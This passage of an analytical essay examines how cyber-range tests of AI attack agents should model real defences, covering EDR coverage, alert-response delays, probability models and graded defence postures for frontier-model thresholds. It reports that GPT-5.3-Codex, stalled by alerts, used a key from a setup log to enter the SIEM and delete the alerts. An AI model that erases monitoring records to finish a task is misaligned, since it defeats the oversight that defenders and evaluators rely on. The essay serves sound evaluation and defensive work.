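Each figure rests on 100 runs, 20 in each of five scenarios. The results show how a test with only a strong defence can mislead. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50% of organisations resemble the weakest level, 30% the middle one and 20% the strongest. Using the formula for $p_{\text{real}}$, Aurora's overall success rate would be

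$$0.5 \times 0.84 + 0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.48 .$$

A test against only the strongest defender would put the fixed-plan attacker at zero. For ZERO-APT, the same weights give about 81%, compared with 52% against the strongest defender. The error is larger for the fixed-plan attacker because it is less adaptable, and its plan works well only until something detects it.

However, the levels don't correspond neatly to real defences. Between the weakest and middle levels, the researchers both added detection rules and removed normal activity from the records, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. A real SOC's records always include normal activity, which means the two stronger defenders had an advantage that no real company has.

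Other rules help the attacker. After a detection, the judge tells the attacker what gave it away, which a real victim wouldn't do. The defender can't isolate a server or change a password. A detected intruder loses one round's work and tries something else, so the experiment tests something more like a defence that blocks individual actions than one that removes the intruder.

Because the attacker and defender take turns, slow alerts aren't a problem. The attacker always waits for the defender to read the records, so it can't finish while an analyst is asleep or busy. Even with this advantage, the strongest defender let ZERO-APT reach its goal in about half the runs.

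### Tests on working systems

Another way to get a realistic defence is to test a system that an organisation already runs. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, from AISI, describes a two-week exercise on a staging version (a separate copy for testing changes) of AISI's research platform. The copy had no real data or ordinary users, but its defences and detection systems exactly matched those of the live platform.

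The exercise assumed an attacker already had a researcher's access to one virtual machine. AISI's staff tried three methods: asking an AI model to review the source code, letting an AI agent attack the system by itself, and letting an agent attack with a security researcher approving each action. Both kinds of attack found a setup error that let an ordinary user reach other people's work. Exploiting it took five steps, and one model found the route for under £150.

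A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the AI agent's activity as a security event. AISI's more advanced system combined scans of the cloud environment with a small sensor on the machines. It flagged some of the activity as unusual, including repeated attempts to obtain other credentials and unexpected network traffic.

The basic system alone would have given an organisation's SOC no alerts. The advanced system would have given it a chance to respond, but AISI doesn't report how soon the alerts came, whether anyone acted on them or whether anything blocked the agent. The exercise therefore shows whether systems at one organisation recorded and recognised the agent's activity, not how often attacks succeed, and AISI probably has more security expertise than most organisations of its size.

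AISI's testers copied a real organisation's defences, including their weaknesses. This avoided one difficulty with ranges, which is deciding what a typical organisation's defences look like. If many organisations ran the same exercise, the results would show both what defences they have and how often attacks succeed against them.

A Stanford comparison of AI agents and professional testers went further and used a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that ARTEMIS, a system of several AI agents, outperformed nine of the ten human participants. This ranking compares attackers, and it measures the university's defences only if its tools and staff treated the test like a real intrusion. If staff let an authorised test continue after an alert, the fifth and sixth conditions are not met during the test, however good the tools are.

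### Which conditions the tests included

The table shows what each test's design supplied. It leaves out ARTEMIS, because the ranking doesn't depend on the university's defences.

| Test | Working agents or sensors | Recording and recognition | Blocking | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | None | None | None | None |
| Zero Energy | Endpoint protection | Automated | Automated | None |
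| Prinos and Brush's lab | On all eight machines, checked before each experiment | Commercial EDR | Automatic, with other policies varying | Automatic isolation, but no analysts |
| MHBench with AI defenders | AI defenders protecting one machine or all of them | Left to the AI defender | Firewall rules set by the AI defender | AI defender, always on |
| CYBER RANGES networks | On managed machines | Open-source monitoring | Only where the AI defender added it | AI defender, always on |
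| ZERO-APT | Sysmon on both servers | Three levels of AI defender | Simulated by the judge | None beyond the judge's ruling |
| AISI's staging platform | As on the live platform | One system missed the activity and another caught some of it | Not reported | Not reported |

None of these tests used a fully configured range. Prinos and Brush's lab came close in coverage and automatic response, but its network was designed to be vulnerable and it had no analysts. In the MHBench runs where every machine was defended, the defenders watched constantly, but they could protect a server by making it useless.

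Alert response in these tests is especially unlike what breach investigators describe. Either nobody handles the alerts or an AI defender works on them continuously. Capita's SOC fell between these two extremes, answering about a quarter of its serious alerts on time. None of the ranges included a defender who reads the right alert several hours late.

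## How gaps combine across a network

A large network almost certainly has a gap somewhere, but an intruder who moves across the network gives defenders several chances to notice. Whether those chances make up for the gap depends mostly on whether the failures are independent or share a cause. The inputs to the calculations below are invented for illustration unless a source is named.

### The chance of a gap somewhere

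Let $n$ be the number of machines in a network and $c$ the chance that any one of them has a working agent. If the machines are independent, so that a gap on one doesn't make a gap on another more or less likely, the chance of at least one gap is

$$1 - c^n .$$

With $c = 0.95$ and $n = 20$, this is about 64%. With 100 machines it is over 99%, and still 63% if $c$ rises to 0.99.

In practice, gaps cluster. Suppose the 20 machines are split evenly among four offices, and each office has a 95% chance of having agents on all its machines and otherwise has none. Average coverage is still 95%, but the chance of a gap falls to $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%. When there is a gap, it leaves at least five machines unprotected. Clustering may be one reason Sophos recorded unprotected systems in only 29% of its cases.

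A gap also helps an intruder only if they can reach the machine and use it. Let $u$ be the chance of that for any one unprotected machine. The chance of at least one useful gap is then

$$1 - \bigl(1 - (1-c)\,u\bigr)^n ,$$

which for the original 20 machines and $u = 0.2$ is about 18% instead of 64%.

For a real network, analysts can replace the single number $u$ with an attack graph, a map of which machines and accounts an intruder can reach from each of the others. *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) assigns a likelihood to each move and calculates how far an intruder is likely to get. An unprotected server adds little to the result if an intruder can't reach anything else from it.

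Attack graphs can also assume independence where it is doubtful. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) assumes that exploiting a flaw on one machine doesn't change the chance of exploiting the same flaw on another. But when 20 machines have the same settings, an intruder who has worked out how to break into the first can usually break into the rest the same way.

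### Repeated chances to catch an intruder

Suppose an intrusion takes five steps, and each of the six conditions from the first section holds with probability 0.9 at each step. Count a step as stopped only if all six hold, so that the tool blocks the activity and a person then removes the intruder. The chance of stopping any one step is $0.9^6$, or about 53%. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one stop is

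$$1 - (1 - 0.9^6)^5 \approx 0.98 .$$

A defence that fails almost half the time at each step would still stop nearly every intruder.

Now suppose that reading alerts is a matter for the whole organisation. With probability 0.9, somebody reads and acts on every alert during the intrusion, and otherwise nobody reads any of them. The other five conditions still vary from step to step. The chance of at least one stop becomes

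$$0.9 \times \bigl(1 - (1 - 0.9^5)^5\bigr) \approx 0.89 .$$

The intruder's chance of success rises from about 2% to 11%, even though the chance of stopping any single step hasn't changed. Adding more steps doesn't help the defender much, because the overall chance of stopping the intruder can never exceed 90%.

Most organisations probably fall somewhere between these cases. The US federal agency described earlier missed one alert but acted on later ones, while Medibank's alerts allegedly all went to one email address. In the table's mixed case, there is a 5% chance that nobody reads any alert. Otherwise, each alert has a 5.3% chance of being missed.

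| What fails for the whole intrusion | One step stopped | At least one stop in 5 steps | At least one stop in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| Reading alerts, in part | 53% | 93% | 95% |
| Reading alerts | 53% | 89% | 90% |
| Reading alerts and blocking, separately | 53% | 81% | 81% |

A tester who measured only single steps would find no difference between these four organisations.

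Machines with an agent later in the route can therefore make up for a missing agent on one server, provided the intruder still has to pass through them, but not for a setting that stops every machine from blocking, because it applies to them too. They also may not help if the one unprotected machine is at the end of the route. An intruder who reaches an unprotected hypervisor that runs all the servers may have no further steps in which to get caught.

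An intruder can also disable or weaken several defences at once by taking over a system that controls them. Gordon and Wyss (2005), in *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*, modelled a building with a fence, a guarded entrance and a vault, where computer networks control some of the sensors and locks. They assumed that a burglar who hacks one of these networks defeats everything it controls. Similarly, an intruder who takes over a security administrator's account could weaken the security agents on hundreds of machines.

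### Does the ceiling depend on needing a person?

The 90% ceiling applies because the calculation requires a person to remove the intruder, and nobody reads the alerts in one intrusion out of ten. If blocking alone could also end an intrusion, and blocking varied by step, the chance of at least one stop would be about 99% with the same rate of unread alerts.

Which version is closer to the truth depends on the intruder. One block could stop an intruder who gives up as easily as the FortiGate attacker, but it probably wouldn't stop one as persistent as the AI agent at Hugging Face.

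If the organisation turns blocking off everywhere, the 90% ceiling returns even in the more favourable version, because the outcome again depends on somebody reading the alerts. Disabled blocking and unread alerts may also have a common cause, such as a security team too small to tune the tool or watch the console.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on protecting the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, describes how to include such a cause. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the chances that two safeguards fail separately, and $q_{cc}$ the chance that a common cause defeats both. The chance that both fail is

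$$q_{cc} + (1 - q_{cc})\, q_1 q_2 .$$

If blocking and alert reading each fail 10% of the time, independently of each other, both fail 1% of the time. Adding a 5% chance that a single cause makes both fail raises that to about 6%. The small security team at Ireland's health service may have been such a cause.

### Checking the result against published models

Engineers who protect nuclear sites use a formula called EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption), which can test the 89% result. Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 2014) describes it for an intruder who passes a series of barriers. For each barrier, the formula multiplies the chances that no earlier barrier detected the intruder, that a sensor at this one does, that a guard interprets the alarm correctly and passes it on, and that the response force arrives in time. It then adds up the results for all the barriers.

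In this example, each of five barriers has a $0.9^5$, or 59%, chance of detection, based on the five conditions that vary. The guard's chance is 0.9, and we assume that the response always arrives in time. The sum is exactly $0.9 \times (1 - (1 - 0.9^5)^5)$, again about 89%.

The two agree because the outcome in EASI depends on the first alarm. If the guard misjudges it, alarms at later barriers don't count. So EASI confirms the arithmetic, but it isn't evidence that people who ignore one alert will ignore the next. That assumption would be too pessimistic for the federal agency.

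Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, don't assume that failures are either wholly shared or wholly separate. They consider two intrusion detectors, $A$ and $B$, with average miss rates $Q_A$ and $Q_B$. The chance that both miss the next attack is

$$Q_A Q_B + \operatorname{cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B) ,$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the detectors' chances of missing each particular attack. The last term, the covariance, is positive when both tend to miss the same attacks and zero when their misses are unrelated.

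The same algebra applies to two steps of one intrusion, with differences between organisations replacing differences between attacks. In the example, defenders fail to stop each step 47% of the time on average. If the steps were independent, the intruder would complete both 22% of the time. But in the 10% of organisations where nobody reads alerts, the intruder always completes both, and in the rest they do so about 17% of the time. The overall rate is therefore 25%, and the three percentage points above the independent rate are the covariance. Over five steps, the intruder completes all of them 11% of the time, compared with 2% if the steps were independent.

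Littlewood and Strigini warn that claims that failures are independent are "rarely (if ever) correct". In some experiments with software written by separate teams, the covariance was much larger than the product of the average failure rates. But covariance can also be negative if each detector is good at catching what the other misses. This may be true of network monitoring and endpoint agents.

The result also depends on how a model represents dependence. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) multiplies the chance that all defences fail by a constant factor $f$ for each defence after the first. Setting $f$ to about 1.49 reproduces the 11% at five steps. At ten steps, that model gives the intruder a 2% chance, but the shared condition still gives 10%. With a constant factor, enough extra defences can overcome any moderate dependence, which is wrong if one failure can defeat them all.

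The same problem limits a hopeful result about AI. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) finds that a few more independent defences can offset an exponential increase in the number of attacks. In one of its examples, five attackers each face ten defences that fail 43% of the time, and the chance that any attacker gets through is 0.1%. Adding a 1% chance of a failure that defeats all ten defences would raise the chance of a breach to about 1.1%, and more defences that share this weakness could not bring it below 1%.

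A recent simulation produced a figure close to the 89% using a different method. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) models three layers of detection, one of them EDR, that together recognise 98.4% of attacks. When an analyst who correctly confirms 90% of real attacks reviews every alert, the final rate drops to 88.5%, but false alarms also drop, from 14.3% to 0.7%.

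This doesn't mean organisations should stop reviewing alerts. Aljumaily and colleagues assume the system acts successfully on every alert the analyst doesn't review, and they acknowledge that failures of automatic response would favour more human review. Their analyst also makes only one decision per attack, whereas an analyst who made several separate decisions could correct an early mistake. Their detection rates are illustrative, so the closeness of the two results supports the reasoning but not the numbers.

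### The race between intruder and response

So far, we have counted any response, however late. But detection is of little use if nobody is available to respond, as Farhang and Grossklags (2017) show in *When to Invest in Security?* with the example of a hijacked plane. In February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked it, told ground control what he had done and flew to Geneva, where he landed at 6:02 a.m. on a Monday. The Swiss Air Force didn't send an escort because it didn't operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

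The security writer Winn Schwartau says a defence holds if getting through it takes longer than detecting the intruder and responding. This generalises the earlier condition for isolating a machine in time.

To apply this to the five-step intrusion, suppose each alert arrives at the start of a step and a response takes three and a half hours. An alert is useful only if the intruder still needs longer than that to finish. As before, there is a 90% chance that somebody is reading the alerts. If so, the other five conditions give each useful alert a 59% chance of getting the intruder stopped.

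| Time per step | Whole intrusion | Alerts that come early enough | Chance of stopping the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 10 hours | 4 of 5 | 87% |
| 1 hour | 5 hours | 2 of 5 | 75% |
| 45 minutes | 3 hours 45 minutes | 1 of 5 | 53% |
| 30 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | None | 0% |

The organisation reads alerts equally well in every row, but its chance of stopping the intruder falls from 87% to zero when the intruder is four times as fast. If the defenders also became four times as fast, responding in a little under an hour, the chance would return to 87%.

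The sudden fall to zero comes from using fixed times. In his 2019 model, Lohn instead gives the defenders a constant chance per hour of finding the intruder. If $\lambda$ is that rate, $\tau$ the time needed to get past each defence and $k$ the number of defences, the intruder gets through undetected with probability

$$e^{-\lambda \tau k} .$$

If defenders take an average of ten hours to find the intruder, and each of five defences takes two hours to get past, the intruder has a 37% chance of getting past all five undetected. If each takes only 30 minutes, the chance is 78%. The decline is smoother, but speed still helps the intruder a great deal. The model also treats detection as the end of the intrusion, so it leaves out the delay between an alert and a response.

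AI won't necessarily make every part of an intrusion faster. Lohn points out that network scans are already automated, phishing has to wait for a person to respond, and copying files depends on network speed. Attackers also often work slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

Defenders can also slow the intruder down. A training module from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, works through an armed raid on a nuclear store. The guards need 140 seconds to reach the building. In the first version, the raiders set off the alarm at the building door 100 seconds before they escape, so the guards arrive too late. Adding a second locked door and restraints on the containers increases the remaining time to 160 seconds, which is enough for the guards to arrive.

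For computer networks, Lohn suggests requiring a person's approval for risky actions, limiting file transfer speeds and locking accounts. These measures slow down staff as well as intruders, so an organisation can't apply them everywhere. They are most useful on the last steps before serious damage, such as deleting backups, provided an earlier step has raised an alert that somebody reads.

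## Which defences a test should run

Whether a fully configured range overstates the resistance that intruders meet depends on how people use the result. Suppose an AI developer runs 100 attacks on such a range and ten succeed. A bank with agents on every machine and a well-staffed SOC could take 10% as a rough guide to its own risk. A health ministry that took it as a guide to the country's hospitals would probably be far too optimistic. The developer may also have to decide whether a 10% success rate is high enough to require extra safeguards under its own rules, which depends on how those rules are worded.

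### Three uses of one result

A fully configured range is well suited to testing whether an AI system can beat strong defences. Ten successes show that it can, but not how often it would beat weaker defences.

To estimate harm across real organisations, testers need an average over several postures. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Posture | Intruder succeeds | Share of attacks, random targets | Share of attacks, softer targets |
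|---|---|---|---|
| Fully configured | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Detect-only mode with slow review of alerts | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| No agents | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Average success | | 44% | 58% |

An intruder who picks organisations at random succeeds in 44% of attacks, more than four times the rate on the fully configured range. If the intruder looks for organisations with weaker defences, as the FortiGate attacker did, the average success rate rises to 58%, even though the AI system is no better and no organisation has changed its settings.

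Harm also depends on what each victim has to lose. Suppose a successful attack costs a fully configured organisation €50 million, one in detect-only mode €5 million and one without agents €1 million, because the organisations with the most to lose spend the most on security. With random targets, the average attack costs €2.9 million. Fully configured organisations bear just over half of the losses, although they suffer only 7% of the breaches. When the intruder moves to less protected targets, the average cost drops to €2.1 million even though more attacks succeed. A government worried about the number of victims and one worried about total losses could therefore care about different postures.

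The third use is to decide whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold that its developer set in advance.

### What counts as "hardened"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for when a model needs extra safeguards. A model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale. It could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

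A model reaches "Critical", the level above High, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it requires them during development too.

These definitions don't say what makes a target hardened. A company with strong passwords, up-to-date software and EDR in detect-only mode might count as reasonably hardened, or it might count only if someone reads its alerts. In the invented example, the model succeeds in 10% of attacks under the stricter reading and perhaps 50% under the looser one.

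OpenAI described the High level differently in a December 2025 post, saying that High models could develop working exploits for unknown flaws in "well-defended systems" or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. "Well-defended" suggests that somebody is defending the system, while "hardened" could describe an unwatched server with good settings. The post also counts helping a human attacker, whereas the framework's examples involve automation. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already called the High threshold "pretty vague" and warned that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automated their work.

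The High threshold is also poorly matched to the harm it is meant to prevent. OpenAI worries that attackers could automate existing kinds of attack and carry out many more of them, and those attacks don't need hardened targets. In the example, a model that could attack only organisations without agents would still threaten a fifth of them all. OpenAI's definition might cover such a model, because it introduces the two routes with the word "including", but a test on a range with only strong defences would not show that the model is dangerous.

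#### How OpenAI applied the thresholds

In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold, but applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution because it could not rule this out. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed 12 of 15 scenarios on OpenAI's own range. But OpenAI said the range didn't yet represent a hardened target, because it lacked defences and monitoring that could disrupt the model. The range also had less clutter than a network that people have used for years, which made the best route easier to find.

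A single gap in the defences can matter a lot. In the "EDR Evasion" scenario, the AI agent has to discover the network's detection rules and avoid triggering them, and too many alerts lock it out for a while. GPT-5.3-Codex at first triggered enough alerts to keep it from finishing, but then it found a key in a setup log, used the key to enter the SIEM, deleted the alerts and captured the flag.

After OpenAI removed this unintended route, the model failed the scenario. Removing it was reasonable if the aim was to measure skill at avoiding detection. But real administrators also leave keys where intruders can find them, so an estimate of real exposure might need to include some networks with that mistake.

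The first Critical rating rests on attacks against hardened software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. The paper also reports that the model went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system. These results are relevant to the first route to Critical, which concerns exploits for well-protected software. OpenAI describes no attack on a network with EDR and a SOC, and the definition of Critical doesn't require one, because either route is enough.

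The security company Irregular tested the same model and concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it showed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI and Irregular can both be right, because a hardened browser may run on a computer that nobody is watching.

Irregular's scores also suggest that models can get better at exploitation without getting better at avoiding defences. GPT-6 Astra solved all of Irregular's vulnerability challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 85%, but they scored 52% and 51% respectively on challenges about evading detection and other defences. GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 53% on Irregular's evasion challenges in February, although Irregular may have changed the set since then. If the pattern holds on whole networks, models would make rapid progress on a range without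 defences and much less on one with fully configured defences.

OpenAI gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical rating in November 2026. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* lists achievements that again concern software, including finding 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and writing working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. These achievements don't show how often the model would get past a monitored network's defences.

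The wording also matters outside the company. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of a public document on how the company's practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice. A regulator who relies on these levels would need to know which defences they refer to.

AISI has stated a result more clearly, so that readers know roughly which organisations it covers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI said Claude Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had network access. AISI said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones.

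### The case for full defences

Two laboratories can agree on what a fully configured range contains much more easily than on which defences a typical hospital has. A fixed, demanding standard lets them repeat each other's tests and compare this year's models with last year's.

Strong defences also resemble those of the targets whose failure would do the most damage, if their owners have spent on security in proportion to that risk. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. An attack on one small company without security agents won't reach that level, though thousands of such attacks might.

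Weak ranges also stop being useful once models can complete them every time. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that AI defenders can keep a range difficult, because progress in AI strengthens the defender as well as the attacker. But if testers upgrade the defender every year, they can't tell from an unchanged score whether the attacker has improved. To compare attackers over time, they would have to keep the old defender.

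AISI and OpenAI come closest to this position, since both treat the lack of defences on their ranges as a limitation, but neither has argued for testing only against full defences.

The main weakness of a test with fully configured defences is that it may give little early warning. If every attack in the test failed, a ministry would have no reason to warn its hospitals, even if the share of poorly defended organisations that the AI system could successfully attack had risen from 20% to 80%.

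### The case for typical defences

A test meant to predict exposure should resemble the networks that intruders will attack. Ghanem comes closest to this view. He says the biggest benefit of AISI's ranges is that testers can build something that represents the systems they are worried about, and so rely less on indirect measures. He doesn't say that those systems should have average defences, and a tester worried about a power grid would build a different range than a tester worried about dental practices.

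The breaches described earlier support this case, since intruders succeeded at organisations that had bought security tools but not fully used them. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among problems that have persisted for decades. If they have lasted that long, a test that leaves them out will probably still be unrealistic next year.

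But one typical network can't represent a varied population. In the invented example, the organisation in the middle is in detect-only mode with slow review, whether the intruder picks targets at random or looks for softer ones. A test on that network gives 50% in both cases, so the tester would miss that looking for softer targets raises the true average from 44% to 58%.

### The case for graded defences

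A graded test runs the same attack against several defensive setups and reports each result in its own row. The bank can look at the row for the setup most like its own network, and the ministry can combine the rows using its best estimate of how hospitals are set up. Anyone who wants a fixed standard can use the row for full defences, so the only drawback of a graded test is the extra time and money.

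Separate results also help defenders decide what to fix. In the example with random targets, installing security agents at every organisation that has none, but leaving them in detect-only mode with slow review, would lower the intruder's average success rate from 44% to 38%. Bringing every organisation now in detect-only mode up to full defences instead would lower it to 24%. This comparison leaves out the cost of each change, but defenders could not make it from a single score.

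Some researchers already vary the defences in their tests. Zheng and Zhu tested attackers against three levels of defence. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared one defender at a key point in the network, a separate defender on every machine, and a single defender with full control of all the machines. Both groups mainly wanted to study attackers and defenders, and neither tried to represent the range of defences in real organisations.

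### Objections to graded tests

Breach data don't supply the population shares, so the 44% in the example could be badly wrong even if every success rate is right. With 50 runs per posture, chance alone would give that average a margin of error of about eight percentage points, while the intruder's move to softer targets changed it by 14 points. More runs can reduce the margin of error, but neither they nor a survey of organisations can show which organisations an intruder will choose.

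For this reason, testers should treat the separate results as the finding and any average as an illustration. Even if they don't know how common each of these three postures is, they can say that the intruder's average success across any mix of them lies between 10% and 80%. That range is wide, but a more precise figure would depend on a guess about the mix.

A range may also have weaker defences than a real network. It may have no threat hunters (people who search telemetry for intruders that no rule has flagged). If testers cut it off from the internet, its EDR may lose contact with the vendor's cloud detection services. Real networks also contain old and unusual programs that an AI system hasn't encountered before. They contain clutter that leads nowhere too, which Ghanem says ranges built for training people often leave out.

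If threat hunters would catch half the intruders who beat the fully configured range, the 10% success rate there should be 5%. Hunters need telemetry, so they would make much less difference to an organisation without security agents. Unfamiliar programs could slow the intruder whatever the organisation's posture. Leaving hunters and unfamiliar programs out of a test can therefore distort the gaps between postures as well as the success rates, and real success rates could be lower than the one measured on a fully configured range.

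Testing weaker postures as well takes more time and work. AISI often has only a short time with a new model before its release, and Ghanem says that the people who could build good ranges are busy defending real systems. Changing the settings on an existing range takes much less engineering than building another, but each added posture still needs its own runs. A tester who can run only two postures should choose full defences and no agents, because most others should fall between them.

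Every added setting gives people something else to dispute. A developer who wants a reassuring result could define "slow review" as two hours, and a critic could define it as two weeks. Testers can limit this by publishing the postures before they run the attacks. People will still disagree about which posture is common, but they will see how much the choice changes the result.

### A minimal graded test

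In the example, full defences and detect-only mode with slow review differ in both blocking and response speed, so the rise from 10% to 50% doesn't show which matters more. Testing all four combinations of the two settings would show this. A network without security agents would be a fifth posture.

| Posture | Agents | Blocking | Response to an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full defences | Every machine | On | After 15 minutes |
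| Blocking with slow review | Every machine | On | After 15 hours |
| Detect-only with quick review | Every machine | Off | After 15 minutes |
| Detect-only with slow review | Every machine | Off | After 15 hours |
| No agents | None | None | None |

A test could set the defenders' response delay at 15 minutes, the fastest target among the monitoring services that the ICO compared with Capita, or at 15 hours, the delay when an alert arrives at 6 p.m. and someone reads it at 9 a.m. the next day. To save the cost of a human SOC, a script could respond after that delay by isolating the machine and resetting the passwords of accounts used on it. A script is easy to repeat, but it can't judge whether an alert is real or follow an intruder to the next machine, so testers should also do a few runs with human analysts to check the results.

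The first setup to add would have security software on most machines but not all. This is more realistic than having none, but the result would depend heavily on which machines the testers left unprotected, so they would need to try several arrangements.

#### What to hold fixed

Everything else should stay the same, including the network and its weaknesses, the intruder's starting point, the detection rules and the tamper protection. So should the AI model and its tools, instructions and budget. Testers should not tell the model which posture it faces. A time limit of 72 hours would give the slow response time to matter, since GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours.

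The network also needs the same ordinary activity in every run, such as staff logging in and backups copying files. Without that activity, every alert would point to the intruder and the script would never isolate a harmless machine.

Each run should start from a fresh copy of the network with no old alerts, because Prinos and Brush found that earlier attacks made Microsoft's software respond faster. The vendor may also update its product during the test. If testers run the postures in random order, an update will affect all of them, not just the last.

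#### How many runs

Ten runs per posture might not distinguish the posture with a 10% success rate in the example from the one with a 50% rate, because three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Fifty runs per posture would usually be enough to distinguish success rates of 10%, 50% and 80%. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate will usually fall between 36% and 64%. If no run succeeds, the true rate is probably below 6%. Smaller differences require far more runs, and testers would need nearly 400 per posture for a good chance of telling 50% from 60%.

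Testing five postures with 50 runs each takes 250 runs. On 20 copies of the range, this would take about eight days if every run lasted 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and more than five weeks if every run reached the 72-hour limit. A tester with less time could start with 20 runs per posture and claim only large differences between postures.

#### What to publish

For each posture, testers should publish the number of runs and successes, not just whether the model passed. OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model can do something at all, but it hides differences between defences. A model with a 10% chance of success per trial would pass about 81% of the time, and one with a 50% chance would almost always pass.

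Testers should also report partial progress. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps on The Last Ones, which is more informative than the number of runs it finished. Testers should also report when the first alert appeared, what the tools blocked, whether the AI system tried to disable a security agent, and how many harmless machines the response cut off. If the model finds an unintended route, as GPT-5.3-Codex did through the setup log, they should report the results from before and after they close it.

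Testers should publish the exact security settings but not the network's layout or weaknesses. Ghanem notes that players of public hacking challenges post their solutions online, where a future model might learn them. Testers could give the full design to an independent reviewer instead.

With published postures, developers could also define their thresholds more clearly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework. OpenAI could specify, for example, that "reasonably hardened" means security tools are set to block on every machine and the response time is 15 hours, and that a model reaches High if it succeeds in more than a quarter of attacks on that posture. People would then know what the rating meant, even if they thought the posture was too weak or the success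 rate too high.
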